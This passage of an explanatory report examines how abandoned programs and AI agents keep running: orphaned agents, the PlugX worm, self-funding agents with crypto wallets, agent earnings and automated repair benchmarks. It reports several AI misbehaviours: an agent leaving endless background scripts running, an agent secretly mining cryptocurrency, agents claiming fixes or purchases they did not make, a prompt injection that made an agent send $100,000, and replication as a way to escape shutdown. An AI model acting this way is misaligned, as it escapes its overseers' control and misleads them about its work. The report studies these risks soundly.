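Other recent figures measure low use rather than abandonment. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* (2026) reports that Cast AI, a cloud automation company, found average use of 5% for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, across 23,000 clusters of machines. That average could mean that every chip worked 5% of the time, or that 5% of the chips worked constantly and people had forgotten the rest. In *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025), most virtual machines used only a fraction of their processor capacity, but many used more than 85% of their memory, so low processor use alone doesn't show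 that a machine has no purpose.

### AI agents whose owners have left

Microsoft (2026) lists orphaned agents, which nobody is responsible for, among ten common security problems with Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents with little or no code. These agents may keep running, answering users and reading company data.

Suppose someone on a support team builds an agent that answers questions by looking up customers in a company database. The builder then leaves, and the company disables their account. Whether the agent can still reach the database depends on how it signs in.

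| How the agent signs in | After the company disables the builder's account |
|---|---|
| With each user's own account | It still works for colleagues who have access |
| With a connection the builder saved | It works for as long as that connection stays valid |
| With a key pasted into the agent | It works until the key expires or someone cancels it |

A saved connection can outlast the account of the person who set it up, according to Obsidian Security's *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026). When someone leaves, the company closes their personal login but may overlook the tokens and service accounts (logins that belong to programs) that they set up for an agent. Obsidian, which sells software for finding such agents, says these credentials "often" remain valid but gives no failure rate. Microsoft says Copilot Studio's tools normally use each user's own account, and the software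 shows a warning to builders who choose to supply their own credentials instead.

*AI Agents* describes a ready-made search that Microsoft's customers can use to list their orphaned agents, meaning those whose owners have left or had their accounts disabled. Microsoft does not publish totals from this search. Obsidian's figures come from unnamed companies and cover agents missing from any inventory, which may include agents whose owners still work there. Neither source supports an estimate of how many orphaned agents exist or how long they last.

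An orphaned agent may also be inactive. Another Microsoft search finds published agents that nobody has used for 30 days. An agent that only answers questions does nothing until someone opens it, though its access still works when they do. An orphaned agent that runs on a schedule could keep changing records every night.

### Background jobs that agents leave behind

AI agents can also start programs that their owners don't know about. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers looked for weaknesses in a group of agents. The agents ran around the clock on rented machines, where they could execute commands.

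In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it. Both ran in loops with no stopping condition. Ash reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash warned that the processes would be hard to manage or stop later, but it left the first two running.

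In another test, two agents passed messages to each other for about an hour, then ended the scheduled jobs that had kept the conversation going. One of them had also created a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The paper does not make clear whether that job ended too.

Ash's scripts could keep running after the provider retired the AI model that wrote them, because a simple loop that checks a file doesn't need a model or a password. Restarting the machine would normally end the loop. A scheduled job usually continues after a restart, but if it runs the agent each time, it needs an available model and a paid account.

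Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their results don't show how common the failures are. In a simpler monitoring test, the agent Ash watched its files for about three minutes and then stopped properly. The agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, and many of those jobs failed to run until a software update on 10 February.

### The PlugX worm

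Some software costs its makers nothing to run because it uses other people's computers. PlugX, for example, is a family of malicious programs that give an attacker remote control of a computer. One version is a worm that copies itself from machine to machine on USB drives. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that a file in this version dates from July 2020.

When someone runs the worm from an infected USB drive, usually by clicking what looks like an ordinary shortcut, the worm copies itself to the computer and sets itself to restart automatically. It then infects other USB drives and copies certain files to a hidden folder on them. It also contacts a fixed internet address to receive commands.

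In September 2023 that address no longer responded. Aimé and Meslay, researchers at the security company Sekoia, took it over for $7 and recorded the requests it received. They had expected a few thousand infected machines, according to The Record. Over six months, their server received requests from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with about 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day.

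These figures count addresses, not infected computers. Many home connections change address, so one computer can appear repeatedly over six months. An office with fifty infected computers may appear only once because the computers share an address. The daily figure is less affected by changing addresses, so it is the better guide to how many computers are infected.

Nor do the figures show how long a single copy lasts. It isn't clear when the operators stopped using the address, and the worm kept making new copies after they had gone. If each copy has a hazard rate h and infects new computers at a rate r, the number of copies N changes according to

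dN/dt = (r − h) × N

The worm can persist as long as it infects new computers at least as fast as owners replace or clean infected ones, even if each computer stays infected for no more than a couple of years. Some of the computers that contacted Sekoia may have caught the worm after its operators left.

The worm could still spread and copy files without its operators, but nobody was sending it commands. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who took over the address could control the infected computers.

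The same weakness made removal possible, because a single reply from the address could trigger the worm's built-in command to delete itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that a clean-up in ten countries, which mainly used this command, sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the American part of the operation removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks by January 2025. The owners were typically unaware of the infection. The command did not clean USB drives, so an infected drive could infect a computer again.

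### Conditions for persistence

These cases suggest that four conditions help an abandoned program keep running: someone else pays for it, its credentials don't expire, it needs few outside services, and nobody keeps an inventory that includes it.

| Case | Who pays | Credentials | Outside services | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comatose server | The company that owns it | None needed to stay on | Electricity | Often missing or incomplete |
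| Orphaned agent | The former owner's employer | May outlast the owner's account | An AI model, the agent platform and any connected systems | Possible, if an administrator checks |
| Ash's scripts | The owner of the agent's machine | None | None beyond the machine | None, unless someone checks what is running |
| PlugX worm | Owners of infected computers | None | None for spreading, one address for commands | None until Sekoia took over the address |

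In the series model, each of the first three conditions removes or lowers a hazard rate. The weather bot, with five separate yearly risks of 10% each, had a 7% chance of running for five years. A program that needed only a server with the same 10% risk would have a 59% chance. If a company owned the server and the risk fell to 2% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be 90%.

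An inventory adds to the risk that an abandoned program will stop, because someone may find the program and switch it off. At the rate implied by the clean-up of comatose servers, the program with a 2% yearly risk would have only a 23% chance of still running after the first year. But an inventory has this effect only if someone acts on it. People can pay for a forgotten subscription for years even though it appears on every card statement.

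Orphaned agents meet these conditions less fully than the worm does. Even if an employer keeps paying and a key stays valid for years, an agent can still stop when a connected system changes its interface or a provider retires its model. An orphaned agent that depends on several such services should usually stop sooner than a script that needs only its own machine.

### Counting only survivors or only failures

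All four conditions come from programs that survived. Testing them would also require programs that met the conditions and stopped anyway, which are much harder to find. A sample of survivors also exaggerates how long programs last, an error known as survivorship bias. A machine that exists for 100 days is 100 times as likely to be running on the day of a survey as one that exists for one day.

The cloud data show how large this effect can be. If new machines appear at a steady rate, the average total life of the machines running on a given day is

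(μ² + σ²) ÷ μ

where μ is the average life of all machines and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much their lives vary. Brand and colleagues report a μ of 2.52 days and a σ of 13.75 days, which gives an average of about 78 days. Someone who surveyed only the machines running that day would find lives about 31 times as long as the average for all machines.

The survey of comatose servers is even more selective, because a machine counts only after it has been on without activity for six months. Suppose owners switch off 99 of every 100 unused machines after one day but forget the other for five years. At any moment, about 95% of the unused machines still switched on would be forgotten ones. A comatose share of 25% is therefore compatible with most abandoned programs stopping quickly.

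Studying only programs that have stopped underestimates how long abandoned programs run. Suppose a researcher follows 100 abandoned bots for a year. Ninety stop after one month each, and ten are still running at the end. If the hazard rate is constant, the right estimate of it is the number of stops divided by the total time that all the bots ran, including the ten that never stopped during the study.

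| Bots included | Stops | Total running time | Estimated hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 90 that stopped | 90 | 7.5 years | 12 per year |
| All 100 | 90 | 17.5 years | 5.1 per year |

Leaving out the survivors more than doubles the estimate. Even with them included, a single average of 5.1 per year describes these bots poorly. The ten that remained went eleven months without a failure after the others had stopped, so their risk is evidently much lower.

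A cloud provider could avoid both errors by selecting every program whose owner stopped logging in during a particular month and following it for several years. It would need to record why each program stopped, and count any still running at the end as having lasted at least that long.

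## Can an AI agent earn enough to pay its own bills?

Most of the programs that outlasted their owners' attention did so because somebody else kept paying for the machine. An AI agent with enough income could pay its own bills, so it would not be shut down for nonpayment after its owner had gone. Companies already sell products that let agents spend an owner's money, and free software can give an agent its own wallet for holding funds within minutes. But to keep running indefinitely without a sponsor, an agent would have to earn more than it costs to run, and so far there is little evidence that agents can.

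### Paying by card and paying from a wallet

If the weather bot were an AI agent, the hobbyist could connect a payment card and let it choose which forecasts to buy. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several products that let agents buy things this way, through existing card networks and bank accounts. The agent would be spending the hobbyist's money, so its payments would fail if the card expired, as a simple script's would. Banks also have to identify their customers, and they can halt a payment or freeze an account.

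An AI agent can create its own digital wallet, because doing so doesn't require a bank or a name. A wallet consists of a secret key and a public address on a blockchain, which is a shared record of payments kept by many computers. The agent can store the key on its server, and anyone who has the key can send money from the address. Many agents' wallets hold stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. One USDC, for example, is worth about one US dollar.

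The x402 protocol is an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. If a weather company used it, buying a forecast would take four steps:

1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The company's server replies with code 402, the standard web code for "payment required", and gives the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with its secret key and sends the request again with the payment attached.
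4. The company, or a payment service working for it, checks the signature, collects the money and returns the forecast.

The agent doesn't need a card number or an account with the weather company. If OpenWeather had accepted payments like these, an agent with a wallet could have paid for version 3.0 of the forecast service without a human entering card details.

Marino and Juels note that the companies that issue stablecoins can still block an address and freeze or confiscate its funds. Exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money can also refuse a customer. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both technologies, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues see promise in the low fees and in a system that doesn't require a human account holder. But they think supporters have mostly shown that such payments are possible, and still need to show with numbers that they work better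 than the alternatives.

### An agent that stops when its balance reaches zero

Conway Research's *Automaton*, free software from 2026, is an attempt to build an agent that pays its own bills from its own wallet. When it first starts, it creates the wallet, uses it to obtain an API key, and begins following its creator's opening instruction. It then repeats a loop in which the AI model reads its balance and message history, decides what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. A separate scheduled process checks the balance even while the loop is paused.

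The balance determines how much the agent can do:

| Balance | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading AI model and runs its scheduled checks often |
| Low | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Zero | Stops |

An agent can keep running much longer by cutting its costs. Suppose it starts with $100 and costs $10 a day, but switches to a weaker model and costs $2 a day once its balance falls to $40. Without any income, it would run for 26 days instead of 10. However, it would spend the last 20 days on the weaker model, when it most needed to find paid work.

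The agent buys its computing from Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and AI models for stablecoins and requires no human account. According to Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, Conway's contribution was to combine wallets for agents, x402 and scheduled wake-ups, all of which already existed. Bankless adds that nobody has yet verified whether Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale. If Conway Cloud closed, an agent that relied on it for both its server and its model could lose both at once.

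An Automaton that is still running may not have earned anything, because its creator can add money using a command in the software. The documentation doesn't report what any of these agents have earned. Built-in rules forbid them from spamming, committing fraud or harming people, even if they would otherwise run out of money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the project, arguing that agents should not operate for long periods without human feedback.

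### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a formula for when an agent can fund itself. Its expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, has to at least equal its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the expected revenue. The five costs are:

- C_inf, inference, which means running the AI model
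- C_tool, outside tools and APIs
- C_cloud, servers and storage
- C_tx, fees for sending payments
- C_retry, work wasted on failures and repeated attempts

Retries can cost an agent more than its other expenses. If each attempt at a job costs $2 and one attempt in five succeeds, the agent spends an average of $10 per completed job, $8 of it on failed attempts.

An agent can satisfy this condition on average and still run out of money. Suppose it costs $10 a day and has a 4% chance each day of winning a $300 prize. It earns $12 a day on average, so it passes the test. Let q be the chance that its balance ever falls $10 below today's level. There is a 96% chance that this happens on the first day. Otherwise the balance rises by $290, and would then have to fall by $300, or thirty steps of $10. Therefore

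q = 0.96 + 0.04 × q³⁰

The solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.987. An agent that starts with $300 is thirty steps from zero, so its chance of eventually running out is q³⁰, or 68%. With $3,000 the chance is q³⁰⁰, or about 2%. If average income only equalled costs, an agent with such irregular earnings would eventually run out however much it started with. Qu and colleagues therefore describe an agent that keeps a reserve.

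They also define four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using an owner's accounts and money | The owner ends the program or cancels its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | Whoever controls its server or account shuts it down |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers and move its keys, instructions and memory to them | Others remove copies faster than it makes them, or its methods stop working |
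| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy | No single owner or company can easily stop it |

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for level 4 already exist separately and that such agents could appear soon. They acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and they know of no thorough benchmark that measures both what an agent earns and what it spends.

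A wallet lets an agent pay its bills automatically, but a hosting company can still switch off its server no matter how much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues recognise this problem at level 2, and their answer is replication. If an agent can start new copies faster than others remove them, some copies will remain. But every copy still runs on somebody's server, so replication only spreads the dependence over several companies. If all the copies use the same AI model, the model's provider can still stop them together. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the possible dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but they call for research into which of these threats are realistic.

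The PlugX worm persisted in a similar way, but its copies cost its makers nothing. Each copy of an agent that pays its own way adds another bill, so ten copies of an agent that loses $9 a day would lose about $90 a day unless they found new customers.

### Two agents that tried to earn a living

In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an AI agent a server and a wallet containing 21.5 USDC, and told it to pay for itself. According to the developer's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people seek donations for projects, the agent earned 1.11 USDC in a month, bringing the wallet to 22.61 USDC. The server cost about $10 a day.

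According to the proposal, the agent's costs were roughly 125 times its earnings, but that ratio fits only two weeks of server costs. A full 30-day month at $10 a day comes to $300, about 270 times what the agent earned. The gap may be even wider, because the proposal describes the $10 as the cost of the server, which may not include the AI model.

The agent seems to have been better at the work than at making money from it. It entered 50 contests for bounties, which are rewards for completing a posted task. None of its entries was rejected, and two came first, one against 128 people, but it earned about two cents per entry. All its income came from bounties posted by humans, and it never sold a service.

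The developer also checked the x402 registry, which on 21 August listed 15,155 services with total sales of about $32,000 over 30 days. One gift card service accounted for 68% of the sales. The others made about $10,000 in total, an average of less than 70 cents each, and the median listing earned two cents a month. That $10,000 would support only about 34 agents costing $300 a month each. By 31 August, the registry had shrunk to 14,441 listings. On another marketplace, OpenTask, 290 agents were offering their services, but nobody had ever hired one.

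This is a single, self-reported case. Anyone can check the wallet's balance, but the server cost is an estimate. The agent also drafted much of the proposal, which asks for $8,000 to continue the project. The developer concedes that one failure can't show whether agents in general can't earn a living or this one just wasn't good enough. The registry count is more informative about the market, although it leaves out sales made elsewhere.

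An AI agent that publishes as samiopenlife reports a much larger loss in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, though a smaller one relative to its income. Its costs were about 47 times its earnings. The $2,370 may be a budget rather than a measured bill, since it equals 79 days at the agent's budget of $30 a day for running the AI model. The $50 came from one job in the second week, building a bot for a client, and paid for less than two days.

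The agent then tried to find more work. Two publishing sites suspended its accounts, and a third limited how often it could post. One job market rejected all the agent's bids, and it got no work from another. It kept writing articles and built a small website for other agents, but neither brought in money. This too is a single, self-reported case with no public wallet to check, and the article includes an appeal for readers to help by buying a $5 collection of essays.

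Qu and colleagues cite a more successful example from 2025, in which an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. That is about ten cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write and publish. Qu and colleagues don't give the agent's costs, and one good week is little evidence that the income would last.

### Shops run by AI agents

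AI agents have done better with customers nearby. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an agent called Claudius. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, a web browser and better records of customers and stock, including what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. These changes raised its prices and made its delivery estimates longer but more realistic. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

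A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less helpful. After it started running, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable in spite of this agent.

The shop's profits don't show that it met the break-even condition. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits include the cost of running the AI models. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a human to check every purchase. People also delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stopped some bad decisions. In one case, Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree to a contract for onions until an employee pointed out that US law bans such deals.

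*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. The shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, doubts that humans could run the original vending machine much better. He says the café and shop are harder to run because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

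Lichtenberg doesn't report profits for any of these businesses. A company could keep a shop open for months while it lost money, so the shop's survival alone isn't evidence that the agent can cover its own costs. In another test, about 25 Fortune magazine journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before.

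### How much freelance work AI can complete

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures whether AI agents can do paid work once somebody has found the customer. It covers 240 projects from experienced freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's instructions and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

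The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is the latest top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, but it predates models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

Some reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5 a slightly different score of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

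The index also allows a rough test of the break-even condition. The original clients paid $632.60 per project on average, and the Center for AI Safety limited how much each agent could spend on an attempt. Multiplying the average price by the success rate gives the expected income per attempt:

| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
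| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Opus 4.8 would roughly break even if it spent the full $50 every time. Fable 5 would profit only if it spent less than $100 on average, which is possible because the Center chose limits that most attempts would not reach. By this measure, the most capable model isn't necessarily the most profitable.

These estimates assume that the successful projects were worth as much as the rest. The Center found that projects that took humans longer were no less likely to succeed, which gives the assumption some support. But a few expensive projects raise the average price. At the median price of $200, Fable 5 would earn only $32 per attempt.

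An agent could do much better by accepting only the jobs it can complete. Fable 5 could spend its full $150 on an average-priced project and still make over $480 if the client accepted the work. But the Center found that AI agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge would deliver many projects that clients refused to pay for, and its reputation would suffer.

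Newer models still fall short in some tests of everyday office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, regularly do. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

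### Finding somebody who will pay

Every project in the Remote Labor Index began with a client who had already agreed to pay a freelancer. The index excludes work that needs direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the agent receives all the information it needs at the start and delivers its work once. Real clients often change their minds, answer questions and ask for revisions. Brand and Burnham conclude that progress on such tests should make AI more useful for separate tasks, but even high scores would not show that it could take over a whole job.

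An agent's expected revenue is roughly the number of jobs it is offered, multiplied by its success rate and the average price, so doubling the success rate makes no difference if nobody offers it a job. The agent in the wallet experiment did acceptable work but had no buyers. Anthropic had provided Claudius with customers, a building full of colleagues who wanted snacks and enjoyed testing it. Neither agent found its own customers in an ordinary market.

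A recent model can at least produce a credible plan for earning enough to pay its own bills. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that alerts equipment sellers to planned park and water projects before local governments invite bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and prepared prices and a marketing plan.

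Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if his business students had submitted it. The model's estimate of its chance of success was 20% to 40%. If success meant earning $20,000 and failure meant earning nothing, the expected revenue would be $4,000 to $8,000 a year, or about $11 to $22 a day. That would cover the $10-a-day server in the wallet experiment, but not samiopenlife's $30 budget. Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch, so it tested planning but not sales. He worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return.

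### Cheaper models and larger starting funds

An agent could fund itself more easily if it cost less to run, and much of the saving can come from using its model less. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. An agent that read 10,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 once a day would pay 12 cents a day, or $3.60 a month. A server at $5 a month would bring the total to $8.60.

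At that price, an income of $1.11 a month would fall short by a factor of about eight instead of 270. But an agent that used its model only once a day might also win fewer bounties. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, so a self-funding agent might do better with a cheaper model.

Falling model prices also help an agent's competitors. If a blog post costs ten cents to produce and sells for twelve, a cheaper model raises the profit at first. But other people can then run the same kind of agent and charge less per post. The agent benefits for longer if it has something others can't easily copy, such as regular customers or data that took months to collect.

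An agent can also pass its bills on to someone else. Marino and Juels describe how researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining earns tokens in return for computing work. When someone else pays for the computer, even a small amount of mining is profitable for whoever keeps the tokens.

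An agent wouldn't need customers if its owner left it a large enough fund. An agent that costs $10 a day to run needs $3,650 a year, so $36,500 would cover ten years at constant prices. If the fund earned 4% a year after inflation, $91,250 would cover the same costs indefinitely. The agent would then no longer be at risk of stopping over unpaid bills, but this arrangement would be more like prepaying for a server than running a business.

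At least one agent has controlled assets on that scale. Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a meme token, a cryptocurrency whose value depends mostly on online enthusiasm. By promoting the token, the agent helped raise the value of its holding to over $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. That amount would pay for a $10-a-day agent for more than 270 years, but selling a large holding could push down the token's price, and the price could also fall when people lost interest.

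A large balance can also disappear in a single payment. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send someone $100 worth of tokens but sent $450,000 worth. Another, AIxbt, lost $100,000 in cryptocurrency after an attacker inserted commands that made it send the money. Blockchain payments normally can't be reversed, whereas banks can often reverse a mistaken transfer.

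## Can an AI agent repair what breaks and keep its accounts?

When OpenWeather closed version 2.5 of its forecast service, the weather bot needed a new address in its code and a new subscription, so money alone would not have kept it running. An AI agent in charge of the bot could probably have changed the address within minutes, but whether it could have subscribed depended on what OpenWeather would accept.

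Other causes of failure differ in the same way. Some need only skill to repair, while others need somebody's agreement.

| What goes wrong | What the repair takes | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A weather API renames a field | Edit the code and check the output | Nobody's |
| A library update breaks the program | Change the affected code or keep the old version | Nobody's |
| A renewal script is too slow for shorter certificates | Change its schedule | Nobody's, while the domain and server still work |
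| A provider retires the AI model | Change the model's name and settings before the retirement date | The provider's, for continued access |
| A platform suspends the account | Appeal | The platform's |
| A service asks for proof of identity | Supply a person's or company's documents | The service's, and that person's or company's |

### Adding repair to the survival formula

Suppose the agent successfully repairs a share r of the changes that would otherwise have stopped the bot. Only the remaining 1 − r are fatal, so the hazard rate falls to (1 − r) times its old value. If H is the sum of the original hazard rates, the chance of surviving to time t becomes

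S(t) = exp(−(1 − r) × H × t)

For the bot with five dependencies, each with a 10% yearly risk, H is about 0.53 per year. The bot would face an average of 2.6 potentially fatal changes in five years. Without repairs, it would have a 7% chance of lasting that long. With r at 90%, that chance rises to about 77%, and the bot's average life increases from 1.9 years to 19.

A single dependency that the agent can't repair removes much of this gain. If the agent repairs 90% of the changes in four dependencies but none in the fifth, the program has a 48% chance of lasting five years. Repairing every change in the first four would raise this only to 59%, the same as for a program with just one dependency and no repairs.

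The agent also can't repair a fault that stops the agent itself. If it runs on the bot's server, it stops when the server does. It also needs an AI model to diagnose faults, which adds a sixth dependency. If the model has the same 10% yearly risk, and the agent can repair neither the server nor the model, the chance that the bot is still running after five years falls to 28%. A second copy of the agent on another company's server would help only with server failures.

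Some of these faults come with a warning. Unlike an abandoned script, an agent can read a deprecation notice and switch to another model while the old one still works. After the retirement date, it may be too late to switch.

### How often AI repairs broken updates

Much of the research on automatic repair uses BUMP, a collection of Java projects in which updating one library makes a working build fail. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the error message, the faulty line and a list of what had changed in the library. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, fixed 78% of individual compilation errors but only 27% of whole builds. A build fails if even one error remains, so if each repair had an independent 78% chance of success, a build with five errors would work only 29% of the time.

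A year later, Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, let agents compile the code, read the errors and try again. The best combination of model and tools fixed 78.6% of 157 compilation failures from BUMP. The improvement over 27% is partly due to an easier standard, because this study required only that the code compile again, whereas the earlier one also required it to pass its tests.

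For a harder test, Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, collected 203 real updates that had required a person to edit the code. In one of them, a new version of glob, a library that finds files, had renamed a function:

```
Before:  glob.sync(path)
After:   globSync(path)
```

The agent had to install the new version, find every place that used the old name, and pass tests it could not see. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 updates (49.3%). All ten agents tested failed on the same 65 updates. General instructions to read the migration guide, search for all affected code and test the result raised the best score to 56.7%.

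Luo and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by cause, and some attempts fell into more than one group. In 36.5%, the agent had updated some of the affected code but missed the rest. For example, when a library switched its identification numbers to a larger number type, two agents changed the main code but left a helper function that converted the numbers back. In 31.5% of the failed attempts, the repaired program ran but behaved wrongly, and in 28.6% the agent had misdiagnosed the problem.

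These updates were harder than average because Luo and colleagues had excluded the ones that needed no code changes. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) included easy ones too. Its 307 upgrades replaced library versions with known security flaws, and an attempt passed only if the flaw was gone and the project still worked. Changing only the version number succeeded 46.9% of the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded 59.6% of the time on its own and 77.5% with the results of a security scan. An agent made by Snyk, the company that ran the study, reached 90.2%.

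Without the scan, Claude Code failed 124 times, and in 70 of those failures it left the flaw in place but reported fixing it. Major upgrades were harder for every agent, with success rates from 42% to 81%.

Models write working code for a changed interface much more often when they have current documentation, because their training data may describe an older version. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), their code ran 42.55% of the time when they had only a description of the change, and 66.36% of the time when they also had the documentation.

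Agents can also repair live systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on faults planted in running applications. A repair had to restore service under continuing traffic, leave protected data intact and, in many cases, survive a restart. The best agent succeeded 64.3% of the time.

The survival formula gives a rough idea of what such rates would mean for the weather bot if they applied equally to all five of its dependencies:

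| Test | Share repaired | Bot's chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 7% |
| Java builds, 2025 | 27% | 15% |
| Updates that needed code changes, 2026 | 49% | 26% |
| Faults in live applications, 2026 | 64% | 39% |
| Java compilation failures, 2026 | 79% | 57% |

The bot's code is much shorter than the code in most of these projects, so an agent might do better than the results in the table. But an unattended agent would first have to notice the problem, and in most of these tests somebody told the agent there was one.

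*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could look after a live service when they were woken every two minutes and had only a stream of alerts to show what was wrong. The best scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents rarely finished a repair in time. In another test, which used separate, clearly described incidents, agents had succeeded up to 78.5% of the time. *SRE-Marathon* kept about six faults active at once, each lasting only four to twelve minutes. A small bot would face much milder conditions, and an agent in charge of a daily forecast could spend all night on one fault.

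### Repairs that run but give wrong results

A bad repair can be worse than none if it hides a failure that would otherwise be noticed. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied 60 documented changes in the widely used software Python, Node.js and SQLite. After one change, a program still ran but displayed a priority level as "3" instead of "HIGH". After another, a program still ran but added numbers more accurately, so its totals no longer matched a company's stored accounts.

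They then tested how well a final check caught wrong repairs. A check on typical inputs let through 41% of them. Adding one unusual input, chosen after reading the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. These figures cover repairs assembled from a menu of ready-made code fragments. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input still helped, but by varying amounts. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that made few mistakes, the share of wrong programs that passed fell only from 71% to 48%.

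Suppose the weather company switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the agent checks only that each temperature is between −30 and 45. A winter temperature of 5°C now arrives as 41, which passes the check, but a summer temperature of 20°C arrives as 68, which fails. An agent that tested its repair only in January could publish wrong forecasts for months.

Some changes also have no safe repair. Chen, Zhu and colleagues included such cases in their tests, and the right response was to release nothing. An ordinary script often releases nothing because it crashes, but an agent that keeps trying until something runs may release something anyway.

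The survival formula can be used to estimate both how many bots are still running and how many are still correct. Suppose the agent correctly repairs 80% of potentially fatal changes, makes wrong repairs that pass its checks for another 10%, and fails to repair the remaining 10%. After five years, 77% of such bots would still be running but only 59% would still be correct, so nearly a quarter of the running bots would be publishing wrong results.

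### Maintaining software over many changes

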